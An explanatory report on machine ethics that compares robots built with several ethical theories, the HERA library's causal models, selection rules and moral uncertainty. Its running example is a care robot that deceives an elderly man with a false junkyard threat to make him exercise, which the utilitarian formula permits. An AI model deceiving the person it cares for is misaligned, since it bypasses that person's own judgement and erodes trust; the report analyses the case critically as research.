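# Robots with several ethical theories: user-chosen principles, machine-chosen principles, and what to do when principles conflict

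## What does it mean for a robot to have more than one ethical theory?

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build robots and software that take moral considerations into account when they act. Many of their designs start from an ethical theory (a general account of what makes actions right or wrong) and turn it into an ethical principle, a rule precise enough for a program to test an action against. Often one theory supplies all the principles, but some machines use two or more theories or principles, and then someone or something has to decide which one governs a given action.

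*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a case where the decision matters. A care robot in the home of an elderly man, Mr. Smith, has to get him to exercise more and eat healthily. Mr. Smith is very unmotivated, so the robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is false, but Mr. Smith believes it, exercises every day and becomes healthier.

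The utilitarian principle permits the robot to lie, because the false belief is a small harm and good health is a much larger benefit. It forbids the robot to keep quiet, since that leaves Mr. Smith unhealthy when a better option was available. The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, forbids the lie. It allows harm as a side effect of doing good but never as the means, and here Mr. Smith's false belief is what gets him to exercise. Both principles have serious defenders, so it would be odd to call either verdict a malfunction.

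Still, there are two reasons to be wary of this example. Lindner and colleagues gave the robot only two options, whereas a human carer would look for a third, such as a walk together or a frank talk about his heart. They also chose their principles because these disagree about the dilemmas in the paper. Theories may agree more in other cases. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked ethics experts to apply several frameworks, including utilitarian and Kantian ones, to a robot that sorts pills with an older adult. Most of the frameworks led to caution about deception when the person was performing badly at this high-risk task.

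### The theories, applied to Mr. Smith

Utilitarians hold that the right action is one that produces at least as much total well-being as any alternative, counting everyone affected. Act utilitarians apply this test to each action, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules, which they then follow even when breaking one would do more good. The difference could matter for Mr. Smith, because if a rule let care robots lie whenever lying helps, the loss of trust might outweigh the benefits of more exercise. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, found that nearly all machines that judge actions by their consequences use the act version.

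Immanuel Kant's ethics is the best-known form of deontology, the family of theories that start from duties and rules. Kant held that one should act only on a principle one could will everybody to follow, and that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but accidentally tells her the truth because he has the route wrong himself. A Kantian would say John still did wrong, because intentions also matter. The junkyard story would almost certainly fail Kant's tests, since it works by bypassing Mr. Smith's own judgement.

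The twentieth-century British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that there were several basic duties with no fixed order among them. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists beneficence, fidelity, gratitude, justice, reparation and self-improvement. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given situation. For the care robot, fidelity (under which Ross put truthfulness) conflicts with beneficence, and Ross offered no formula for weighing them, so whoever programs the robot has to supply the weights.

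Virtue ethicists consider character before actions. The right action is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. Aristotle's examples of virtues include justice, courage and temperance. An honest carer would not tell the junkyard story, but a kind one might.

The principle of double effect covers actions that have both good and bad results. It permits such an action if the action is not bad in itself, the agent intends the good and not the harm, the harm is not a means to the good, and the good is great enough to justify the harm. If lying counts as bad in itself, the robot's lie fails the first condition. If only the false belief counts as bad, the lie meets every condition except the one about means.

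Under the maximin rule, which comes from decision theory, one picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Zhong and colleagues describe a close relative, the principle of least bad consequence, which several machines use. In the case as Lindner and colleagues describe it, the worst outcome of lying is a false belief and the worst outcome of honesty is ill health, so a maximin robot would lie. It might choose honesty instead if the possible outcomes of lying included Mr. Smith finding out and never trusting the robot again.

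The name of a robot's ethical theory therefore doesn't fully determine how the robot will judge a case. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), people debated with a robot whether a lie was permissible in a given situation. Participants who leaned utilitarian argued both for and against lying, and so did those who leaned deontological. A builder who programs a robot with utilitarianism must still decide what counts as a harm and how large each harm is.

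### Explicit ethical agents and how people build them

Many machines affect people morally without containing any ethics. The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four levels. Ethical-impact agents merely have moral effects. Moor's example, which Zhong and colleagues retell, is the robotic camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because of how its designers built it, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum without any representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them, roughly as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Full ethical agents, of which humans are the only accepted examples, can also justify their judgements and have consciousness and free will.

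A robot that tests the junkyard lie against utilitarianism and double effect belongs at or near the explicit level. Under Moor's 2009 definition, quoted in *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, explicit agents faced with conflicting principles "can work out reasonable resolutions", so a robot that only reported the two verdicts would not quite qualify.

In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach named the two basic ways to build such a machine top-down and bottom-up. Top-down builders take an existing theory and write it into the program. For Mr. Smith's robot, they would write out the utilitarian test, supply the options and their effects, and let the program compute the verdict. The resulting behaviour is predictable. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that it is also easier to verify, because computer scientists have a long history of proving things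 about symbolic programs. The weak point is translating the theory into code, since a programmer who turns "well-being" into a number may lose or distort part of its meaning.

Bottom-up builders instead give a learning system examples, perhaps a few thousand human judgements about carers who lied to patients, and let it find the pattern. Such a system can answer in cases nobody foresaw. But it may have learned the wrong pattern, and if it is a neural network, finding out why it approved a particular lie is hard.

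### Two meanings of "hybrid"

Researchers call a combination of top-down and bottom-up methods a hybrid. MedEthEx, a 2006 advice program for health workers, is one example. Its builders gave it the duties from a standard work on biomedical ethics (respect for patients' autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). An ethicist then supplied judgements on training cases, and the program learned from them how to weigh the duties against each other. *Specifying Agent Ethics* describes another kind of hybrid, in which the machine learns how good or bad various outcomes are and then applies a fixed theory to those values.

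"Hybrid" can also describe a machine that combines ethical theories, whatever the method. The word has this sense in the name of HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agent"), the software library that Lindner and colleagues use for the lying case. A machine can be hybrid in one sense without being hybrid in the other. MedEthEx combines rules with learning, yet Tolmeijer and colleagues class it as purely deontological. HERA combines several principles, and its programmers wrote them all as logical formulae.

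Some authors keep the two meanings of "hybrid" separate. *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023) proposes a hybrid approach to design and, separately, a hierarchy for combining moral paradigms. Tolmeijer and colleagues also count the two kinds separately, but they call both "hybrid", and each makes up roughly a quarter of the machines they surveyed, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The mixture of theories is the relevant kind for deciding what Mr. Smith's robot should do when its principles disagree.

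### How many such machines there are

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and arrived at 49 papers describing 48 machines. Their classification by ethical theory contains these entries:

| Type | What the machine contains | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Single theory | One type of ethical theory | 26 |
| Hybrid with a ranking | Two or more theories, one of them dominant | 7 |
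| Hybrid without a ranking | Two or more theories, none of them dominant | 5 |
| Configurable | A framework that accepts different theories | 4 |
| Ambiguous | Too little detail, or no recognisable moral theory | 8 |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper is counted once for each of its two machines. About half the entries are single-theory machines, about a quarter are hybrids, and just under a tenth are configurable.

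In six of the seven ranked hybrids, duties come first and consequences second, but consequences can still decide what the robot does. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention a possible design that follows rules and maximizes utility only when the rules conflict. If such a robot's only rule is "do not lie", it tells Mr. Smith the truth. If it also has the rule "promote your patient's health", the two rules conflict, so it maximizes utility and lies. When a hybrid doesn't rank its theories, the designer needs another way to handle disagreements between them. A configurable system has no settled theory until someone installs one.

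The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Two philosophers and a computer scientist did the ethical classification, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four papers, which they labelled ambiguous. The team sent a draft to 45 researchers whose systems it covered. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor.

A few of the survey's classifications look debatable for the purposes of this report. One of the ranked hybrids is a 2017 system that models the principle of double effect. Zhong and colleagues note that many people regard this principle as a blend of deontology and consequentialism, so the label is defensible. But a robot that runs only this principle has nothing to choose between. The survey counts Ethicaa, a design for software agents, as configurable, yet according to *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, its agents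 have a priority order over their principles, which sounds a lot like a ranking. With only 12 hybrids and 4 configurable systems, reclassifying a couple of cases would noticeably change the shares.

The numbers are also out of date, since the newest systems in the classification are from 2018. Tolmeijer and colleagues were surprised to find so few hybrids, because earlier writers had argued that no single classical theory would be enough. They found no evidence that the number was growing.

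Later surveys do not repeat the count. In a March 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative rather than exhaustive overview. They sorted systems by source of guidance, decision method and evaluation, so their tables don't show what share of machines now use more than one theory. They do report a recent rise in machines that draw on virtue ethics, which no machine in the 2020 survey used on its own. As recently as 2024, *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* called virtue ethics the least examined philosophical approach in the field.

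*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review of work on machines that learn from rewards and punishments, found steady growth in such work and a trend towards following no specific moral theory. If that trend holds across the wider field, multi-theory machines may well make up a smaller share of it than they did in 2020. That would not mean researchers had agreed on the best single theory. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found no consensus on which theory suits any particular domain.

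### Who chooses

Without a consensus, someone has to choose, and the literature is not always clear about who. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that in configurable systems the person who implements the system in an actual use case makes the choice, but they later describe a framework that users can adapt to their preferences. In Mr. Smith's home, the implementer might be a technician at a care company and the user Mr. Smith, and they could disagree about whether the robot may lie to him.

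A robot's designer, its user or the robot itself can choose which ethical principle it follows. In designer selection, the people who build the robot fix its principle, or the ranking among its principles, before it is used. In user selection, a person who owns, operates or deploys the robot chooses its principle, ranking or weighting. In autonomous selection, the robot chooses while running which of its principles to follow in the current situation, using a selection rule that people wrote or trained into it.

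## Why give a robot several theories instead of the best one?

Builders have different reasons for giving a robot more than one principle, and those reasons lead them to build different kinds of robots.

Ross's view is the mildest case, since it is a single theory that contains many duties. A robot built on it weighs fidelity against beneficence and always takes both into account.

Song and Yeung's *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* goes further and treats several complete theories as "equally justified" guides to action. Their proposed machine has a decision procedure for each theory and a selection rule that activates whichever one the machine has the information to apply. The active theory then normally decides alone, so if utilitarianism is active, double effect has no influence on what Mr. Smith hears. Song and Yeung don't have to claim that incompatible theories are all true,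 because they are proposing methods for making decisions, and these may differ from what ultimately makes actions right.

On a third view, one theory may well be correct, but we don't know which. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked how to act in that case. The usual method of maximizing expected utility doesn't carry over easily, he pointed out, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximize it. A robot built on this view has a credence in each theory (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) and a rule for combining them. It might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and still tell Mr. Smith the truth, if lying is a grave wrong under the rival theory and honesty is only a modest loss under utilitarianism. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes a learning agent of this kind and claims to be the first concrete implementation.

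The designs would respond differently if a philosopher refuted utilitarianism. The uncertain robot should lower its credence in utilitarianism, possibly to almost nothing. Song and Yeung's machine has no credences, so its builders would have to remove the theory. A Rossian robot could probably carry on as before, since one can have a duty of beneficence even if utilitarianism is false.

Researchers also use "moral uncertainty" in other senses. Lindner and colleagues use it to mean uncertainty about what people value. In one of their examples, a robot starts with no idea whether cakes or deaths are good. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it is 80% sure that the utilitarian principle permits baking a cake rather than killing three people. Nothing it sees changes its confidence in utilitarianism itself. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) instead starts from a small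 number of classes of people with distinct moral preferences. This captures disagreement in society, but a theory's popularity doesn't show that it is true.

### The argument from disagreement

Song and Yeung's main argument for including several theories runs roughly as follows:

1. Several moral theories are defensible, and nobody has shown convincingly that one of them defeats the rest.
2. A builder should install a single theory only with good reason to think it better than its rivals.
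3. So a builder should install several.

Premise 1 seems right. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner write in *A Metaethical Reflection* that people disagree profoundly about what is right, even within a single group or culture. Song and Yeung, following Max Weber, suggest that the disagreement may never end. People choosing moral ends have only conventions, intuitions and partly convincing arguments to guide them, unlike a chess program, which has a clear condition for winning.

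Premise 2 is easier to dispute. Engineers often have to pick one of several defensible options, and a care company might reasonably choose the theory its nurses understand best. The two premises also don't establish the conclusion, since a builder who decides against installing any one theory on its own could install none and train the robot on examples.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that the theories are equally good. Borenstein and his co-authors add that a "correct" theory could still exist despite the disagreement. We would expect not to have identified a best theory if none existed, but also if one existed and was hard to find. So the argument supports the uncertain robot at least as well as Song and Yeung's.

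Song and Yeung argue that looking for the best theory for each job would not settle the disagreement. Even if everyone agrees that a medical robot should give priority to preventing death and suffering, dilemmas remain within each field, and nobody has a good account of which theory belongs to which field. Mr. Smith's case fits their argument, because people who agree that his health matters most can still disagree about lying to protect it. Song and Yeung also deny that Ross escapes the problem, because his list of duties is one more contested theory, and a program that learns the ranking of the duties from ordinary people may learn their prejudices too.

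Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, give a more practical version of the argument. In their example, an obese owner asks his robot for another batch of chocolate muffins to cheer himself up. A robot programmed with ethical egoism, applied here to the owner's interests, bakes them. A utilitarian robot refuses because of the costs to the health system. Whichever theory the builder installs, the robot will act against the views of many of the people it affects, so Rautenbach and Keet want machines that can switch theories. But the robot must still either bake the muffins or refuse, so having both theories satisfies whoever chooses between them and leaves those who disagree as unhappy as before.

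General support for pluralism is little help in choosing among these designs. Harris and Dubljević (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, trace a shift in AI ethics from single theories to pluralism and find pluralism compelling. They include duty-based pluralism, augmented versions of utilitarianism and governance principles from bodies such as UNESCO in this shift, but these would produce very different care robots.

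### Acceptability, doubt and personality

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why a robot should know several principles, some stronger than others. They do not rely on the claim that theories are equally justified.

The first reason is that an action which several principles permit might be acceptable to more people. This assumes that people's moral reactions roughly follow the principles in the robot, and one of Lindner and colleagues' dilemmas gives a reason to doubt that. A boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. The utilitarian principle permits this, and so does the Pareto principle, which permits any option unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Double effect also permits it, because the man would drown anyway, so in the robot's causal model throwing him overboard does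 not cause his death. I would still expect many people to be horrified.

 

There is no such agreement in the lying case. The Pareto principle doesn't settle the disagreement between utilitarianism and double effect either. It permits both lying and not lying, because lying leaves Mr. Smith healthier but misinformed.

The strongest of the three reasons is that a robot with several principles can notice when they disagree, hesitate, and ask a human. A purely utilitarian robot would tell the junkyard story without any sign that the case was difficult. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. Two of them co-wrote the study, and its title calls the results preliminary, but if the finding holds up, disagreement between principles is a useful warning sign. The robot would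 get no warning in the boat case, where the two principles agree. It also needs somebody suitable to ask. It can't ask Mr. Smith whether to lie to him without giving the lie away, so it would have to ask a nurse or a relative. A Rossian robot could do much the same with one theory, by asking for help whenever two duties are nearly equal in weight.

The remaining reason is that different moral views can give robots different personalities. This is a reason to build a software library with many theories, but each robot could still run only one. The reason makes most sense for research. Lindner and colleagues built their robot IMMANUEL partly to study how varied human moral reasoning is, and their experiments suggest that arguing with it helps some people notice their own moral standpoint.

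### The regress

Suppose that Mr. Smith's robot has utilitarianism, double effect and a selection rule. The rule determines whether the robot lies to him, so it is a moral principle too, and people can disagree about selection rules as well as theories. The argument from disagreement then implies that the builder should install several selection rules, plus a further rule for choosing among those, and so on indefinitely. If the builder may stop at one selection rule without proof that it is the best, it is unclear why the builder may not stop at one theory.

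Philosophers have studied a close relative of this problem. Christian Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, considers an agent who is unsure which norms (principles that sort options into permissible and impermissible) are true. Simplified, the argument is:

1. An option is rational for an agent only if some true norm permits it and the agent's beliefs make that norm apply to her.
2. Suppose that whether a norm applies to an agent always depends on her beliefs about it. Then if she has any credence in a rival norm that forbids the option, she needs a higher norm to settle the matter.
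3. At every level, a reasonable agent has some credence in a norm that forbids the option.
4. So no option is ever rational.
5. But agents can sometimes choose rationally.
6. So at least one norm applies to agents whatever they believe about it.

Tarsney states this for idealized agents who can reason at no cost, and argues that the conclusion also applies to real people. He considers two ways out. The first is a proof that the higher levels eventually agree, but it needs strong assumptions, such as that the agent takes only finitely many norms seriously at each level. The second comes from Andrew Sepielli, who suggests in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap* that people need a higher rule only for doubts they are conscious of. A guitarist who isn't consciously unsure about the strings can just play the chord. Tarsney objects that an action is no less reckless because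 the person doesn't feel unsure, and Sepielli largely concedes this.

Tarsney's solution is to stop one level above the moral theories. He argues that an agent should respond appropriately to her beliefs about her reasons, whatever she believes about rationality. He takes this to mean choosing the option with the most reason in its favour on average across the theories, weighting each theory by her credence in it. Other philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, stop a level lower and hold that the true moral theory applies to everyone, even people with good evidence against it. If Weatherson is right, the ideal robot has one theory, though this is little help to a builder who doesn't know which one is true.

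The regress won't make a robot freeze. A robot has only the uncertainty that its builders program into it, so if it has no credences about its selection rule, it just runs the rule. Its builders still have to justify that rule. This is hardest for Song and Yeung, because their reason for refusing to pick one theory applies equally to their selection rule. Builders of an uncertain robot can use Tarsney's answer. Builders of single-theory robots have a similar problem, since any reason for picking utilitarianism is also open to dispute. Choosing a selection rule instead of a theory may still be worthwhile if people agree more about selection rules. A utilitarian and a Kantian will not agree about the junkyard story, but they might both accept a rule that the robot asks the nurse when its principles conflict.

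### Consistency and verification

A robot that switches theories may also treat similar people differently. For example, it might lie to Mr. Smith but be honest with his equally unmotivated neighbour. Rautenbach and Keet favour several theories, but grant that a single theory has the advantage of deterministic behaviour. Borenstein and colleagues warn that a robot may become less predictable as its reasoning becomes more advanced.

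A fixed selection rule gives the same result for the same inputs, but Song and Yeung's rule might switch theories because of differences that don't matter morally. If the robot had detailed medical records for Mr. Smith and none for the neighbour, it could apply utilitarianism to Mr. Smith and a ban on lying to the neighbour. Missing records seem a poor reason to apply a different theory. Song and Yeung speculate that theories between the utilitarian and Kantian extremes would lead to similar behaviour in most cases, which would make such switches less noticeable. Robots that weigh all their duties or theories every time are less exposed to this objection. A robot that is uncertain which theory is right could still change its behaviour as its credences change, much as a person does after changing her mind.

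Critics can also say that a single theory is easier to verify, because the people affected can inspect and approve it and there is no selection rule to check. But *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home that used only the principle of double effect and still went wrong. During a fire at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. Its developers had given the lights a utility of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety a utility of +10. Turning on the lights therefore counted as a bad means to a good end, like Mr. Smith's false belief, and the house did not evacuate the people inside. The developers had missed this problem, and at first they could not agree on how to fix it.

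Programmers have also verified machines with several principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, an agent with ranked principles. Its developers used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to confirm that the agent chose a plan violating a principle only when all the other plans were worse. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues extended the approach to a system that can run different theories and adjusts its values to the context. They required that two contexts that can occur together never assign different values to the same thing. However, their contexts change the values and goals within the system's model, which is easier to check than a switch from one theory to another.

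Each added principle does create more to check, as does the rule for selecting among them. But model checking can confirm only that a robot follows its ranking of principles, not that the ranking is good. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan find no agreed standard for evaluating ethical competence, so there is no accepted test of whether a robot with several theories behaves better than a robot with one.

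### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, would object to all of these robots. As Song and Yeung summarize his view, moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles, because no general principle can capture how morally relevant factors interact. Causing a false belief is usually bad, but if Mr. Smith and the robot are playing poker, bluffing is part of the fun. A robot that always gives false beliefs a utility of −1 will misjudge the poker game, and adding Kantianism to its utilitarianism may only add another rule that fails in the same case.

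Builders can partly meet this objection by letting values depend on context. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, poor visibility in a home has a utility of −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. A particularist will answer that somebody had to list the contexts in advance and that no list is complete. Training a robot on examples avoids the need for a list, but as Song and Yeung point out, the right choice in a future case may depend on a feature missing from the training data.

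Song and Yeung do not claim to refute Dancy, but they doubt that any other design would do better. This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants a robot with one theory, since one principle is no more likely than five to cover every case. It is less convincing to someone who thinks a robot shouldn't make these decisions at all.

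## How does a robot work out what each principle says?

With HERA, the software library behind the lying case, a person writes down what the robot could do, what would happen in each case, and how good or bad each result would be. Lindner and colleagues call this description a causal agency model. They write each principle as a logical formula, which the program checks against the model. An action is permissible under a principle if the formula is true.

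Every principle works from the same description of the situation, including what would happen and how bad a false belief is. So when utilitarianism and double effect disagree about lying to Mr. Smith, the disagreement comes entirely from their formulas.

### Describing the situation

A causal agency model has six parts:

- a set of actions, here lying and refraining from lying
- a set of consequences, each of which is simply true or false once the robot has acted
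- structural equations, which state what makes each consequence true
- the intentions behind each action, meaning the action itself and the results the robot aims at
- utilities, which are whole numbers for how good or bad each action and consequence is
- the options, each of which consists of performing exactly one action

For Mr. Smith, Lindner and colleagues fill in the consequences like this:

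| Consequence | True if | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Smith has a false belief | the robot lies | −1 |
| He is motivated | he has the false belief | 0 |
| He exercises | he is motivated | 0 |
| He is healthy | he exercises | +5 (−5 if he is not healthy) |

Lying and refraining from lying each have a utility of 0 in themselves. If the robot lies, it intends the lie and Mr. Smith's health, but not his false belief.

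The equations must not form a loop, so the program can always start from the chosen action and work out every consequence in turn. There are no probabilities at this stage, so a builder can write that the junkyard story would work or that it wouldn't, but not that it would probably work.

### Testing for causes

The principle of double effect forbids using harm as a means, so the program needs a way to tell what caused what. HERA uses the but-for test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first.

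To run the test, the program sets the suspected cause to false, ignores that variable's own equation, and recomputes everything else. Suppose the robot lies, but the program sets the variable for Mr. Smith's false belief to false, as though he hadn't believed the lie. Then he isn't motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy, so the false belief is a but-for cause of his health.

In HERA, a direct consequence of an action is anything the action causes in this sense. The term is a little misleading, because it covers Mr. Smith's health, which is three steps further along the chain than his false belief.

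### The principles as formulas

For the utilitarian principle, the program calculates a total U(w) for each option w by adding up the utilities of all the consequences that hold under w, including the utilities of things that fail to happen. Option w is permissible if U(w) ≥ U(v) for every alternative v. The total doesn't depend on intentions, causes or the utility of the action itself.

The Pareto principle needs a definition of dominance. Option w dominates option v if:

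1. every good consequence of v is also a consequence of w,
2. w has a good consequence that v lacks, or v has a bad consequence that w lacks, and
3. every bad consequence of w is also a consequence of v.

An option is permissible if no other option dominates it. This test depends only on whether the utilities are positive or negative, not on their sizes.

The formal version of double effect has five conditions, because it splits the requirement about intentions in two. An action a is permissible if:

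1. u(a) ≥ 0, so the action is not bad in itself,
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every consequence c that the agent intends,
3. u(c) > 0 for at least one consequence c that the agent intends,
4. no bad consequence of a is a but-for cause of a good one, and
5. the utilities of a's direct consequences add up to more than 0.

### The verdicts on the lie

Lying has a utility of −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining has a utility of −5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids refraining.

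Double effect forbids the lie, which passes four of the five conditions but fails condition 4. It passes the four because lying has a utility of 0, the robot intends Mr. Smith's health but not the false belief, and the direct consequences add up to 4. It fails condition 4 because the but-for test has shown that a bad consequence, the false belief, causes a good one, Mr. Smith's health.

Neither option dominates the other, so the Pareto principle permits both.

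The builder's numbers affect these verdicts differently. The gap between health and ill health is 10, so the utilitarian principle would permit the lie unless the false belief had a utility below -10. Double effect would forbid the lie if the false belief had any negative utility. If the builder decided that this false belief did no harm and gave it a utility of 0, the lie would pass all five conditions.

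Lindner and colleagues also describe a deontological version of the model, which assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, now because of condition 1. The utilitarian principle ignores the utility of the act, so lying would score the full 5. A builder who moved the penalty to the act to discourage a utilitarian robot from lying would make it more willing to lie.

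### The trolley and the boat

Lindner and colleagues apply the same principles to the sinking boat and to the trolley case, in which a bystander can throw a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five.

| Case | Option | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Trolley | Refrain | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted |
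| Boat | Throw the man overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Boat | Refrain | Forbidden | Not applicable | Forbidden |
| Lying | Lie | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Lying | Refrain | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted |

The trolley case and the lie differ only under double effect. The death of the one person on the side track does nothing to save the five. If the program forces that person to survive, the trolley is still on the side track and the five still live. The death is therefore a side effect, whereas Mr. Smith's false belief is a means.

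Lindner and colleagues mark refraining as "not applicable" because it has no direct consequences in their models, so it makes no sense to apply double effect to it. Later in the same paper, though, they describe refraining from the lie as permissible because it causes nothing. If one applies the formula literally, refraining would be forbidden. An action without direct consequences has no good consequence for the agent to intend, so it fails condition 3, and its total is 0, so it fails condition 5.

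If refraining is permissible, or if double effect doesn't apply to it, Mr. Smith's robot can follow only double effect and stay honest. On the literal reading, the robot has no permissible option. No defender of double effect would want that result, so a builder should probably exempt refraining from the formula.

In the boat case, throwing the man overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have drowned anyway. This is a known weakness of the but-for test. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of someone who shoots a person already about to die of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death, although most people would say that the shooter killed the victim. More elaborate definitions of causation exist for such cases, but HERA does not use them.

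Even a better definition of causation might not change the boat verdict. Suppose the man would have survived the sinking by clinging to the wreckage. Throwing him overboard would then be a but-for cause of his death. But condition 4 forbids only bad consequences that cause good ones, and in the model's equations the boat stays afloat because he is thrown out, not because he dies. If the program forces the man to survive in the water, the other three still live. The direct consequences add up to 3 − 1 = 2, so double effect would still permit throwing him in.

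In the footbridge case, a bystander can stop a trolley by pushing a big man onto the track. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) uses a single variable, "dead on the track", for both the man's death and the position of his body. In that model his death stops the trolley, so it is a means. If the death and the body had separate variables, as in the boat model, the death would be a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Double effect may therefore permit or forbid a killing depending on how the builder's model divides it into variables.

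### When the robot doesn't know what is good

So far the utilities have been fixed. Lindner and colleagues instead give the robot several models with different utilities and assign each model a probability. For the choice between baking a cake and killing three people, the robot has four models, one for each combination of good or bad cakes and good or bad deaths. Each starts with a probability of 0.25.

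The robot then watches people praise or condemn things. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemnation. It updates the four probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation:

| Model | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bad, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
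| Cakes good, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Cakes bad, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cakes good, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot's belief that a principle permits an action is the total probability of the models in which it does. For example, the utilitarian principle permits baking whenever deaths are bad, even if cakes are bad too, because one bad cake is better than three bad deaths. After both observations, the models where deaths are bad have a total probability of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Double effect permits baking whenever cakes are good, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The Pareto principle permits it in every model except the one where cakes are bad and deaths are good, which gives 0.96.

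The two scores reach 0.80 at different points. Praise for the cake raises the double-effect score from 0.50 to 0.80, while the utilitarian score stays at 0.50 until the robot sees someone condemn a death. A utilitarian who learns that cake is good still can't conclude that baking is permissible, because killing might be even better. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarian people also find the praise less informative.

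Killing still has a score of 0.36 under the Pareto principle at the end, against 0.20 under the other two. The Pareto principle ignores how bad each outcome is, so when cakes and deaths are both bad, it permits killing three people because doing so avoids the cake. That is a good reason not to let a robot follow the Pareto principle on its own.

All of this models doubt about what is good, but not doubt about which principle is right. Suppose Mr. Smith's robot thinks there is a 90% chance that false beliefs are bad and a 10% chance that they are harmless. It is then 10% sure that the lie is permissible under double effect and 100% sure that it is permissible under the utilitarian principle. It has no measure of how much to trust each principle, so it can't decide what to do from these two figures alone.

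### What people still have to supply

Somebody has to write the causal model before HERA can judge anything. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Nallur adds that a robot of this kind can't revise its model when it gets new information or enters a new environment. Learning utilities from praise and condemnation is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't add missing consequences to the model. If the model omits the possibility that Mr. Smith might find out about the lie and stop trusting the robot, praising the robot for honesty won't add it.

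The smart home that refused to turn on the lights during a fire ran on Juno, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes as a re-implementation of HERA. Juno applied condition 4 correctly, but to a model in which a trivial electricity cost counted as a harm. Dennis and colleagues' later work lets such values change with the context, but people still write the changes.

HERA also has no rule for combining verdicts, so Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as a hybrid with no specified hierarchy. In Mr. Smith's case, HERA outputs only that the utilitarian principle forbids refraining and that double effect forbids lying. Whoever builds his robot has to add a rule for resolving the conflict.

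A single principle can also fail to settle what the robot should do, because it may permit several options. The slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* session on HERA describe an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues with a rescue robot. If two people are in danger at exactly the same distance, the robot may dither between them and save neither. A utilitarian formula would correctly permit either rescue, but the robot would still need a way to choose one.

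### Adding Kant

The original models don't record whom a consequence affects. Mr. Smith's false belief and his health are just two numbers, with nothing to show that they belong to the same person. Lindner and Bentzen needed that information for Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Their Kantian models replace the utilities with a list of people and a record of who benefits or suffers from each action and consequence, and also state the goals of each action.

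An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On the narrow reading, an action uses someone as a means if it affects them through something that helps cause one of its goals. On the wide reading, an action uses someone as a means if any of its direct consequences affects them. An action is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

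The choice of reading matters in the trolley case. The person on the side track is not a means on the narrow reading, because their death doesn't help save the five. On the wide reading, that person is a means and gets no benefit from the goal, so the principle forbids throwing the switch. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to whoever writes the model.

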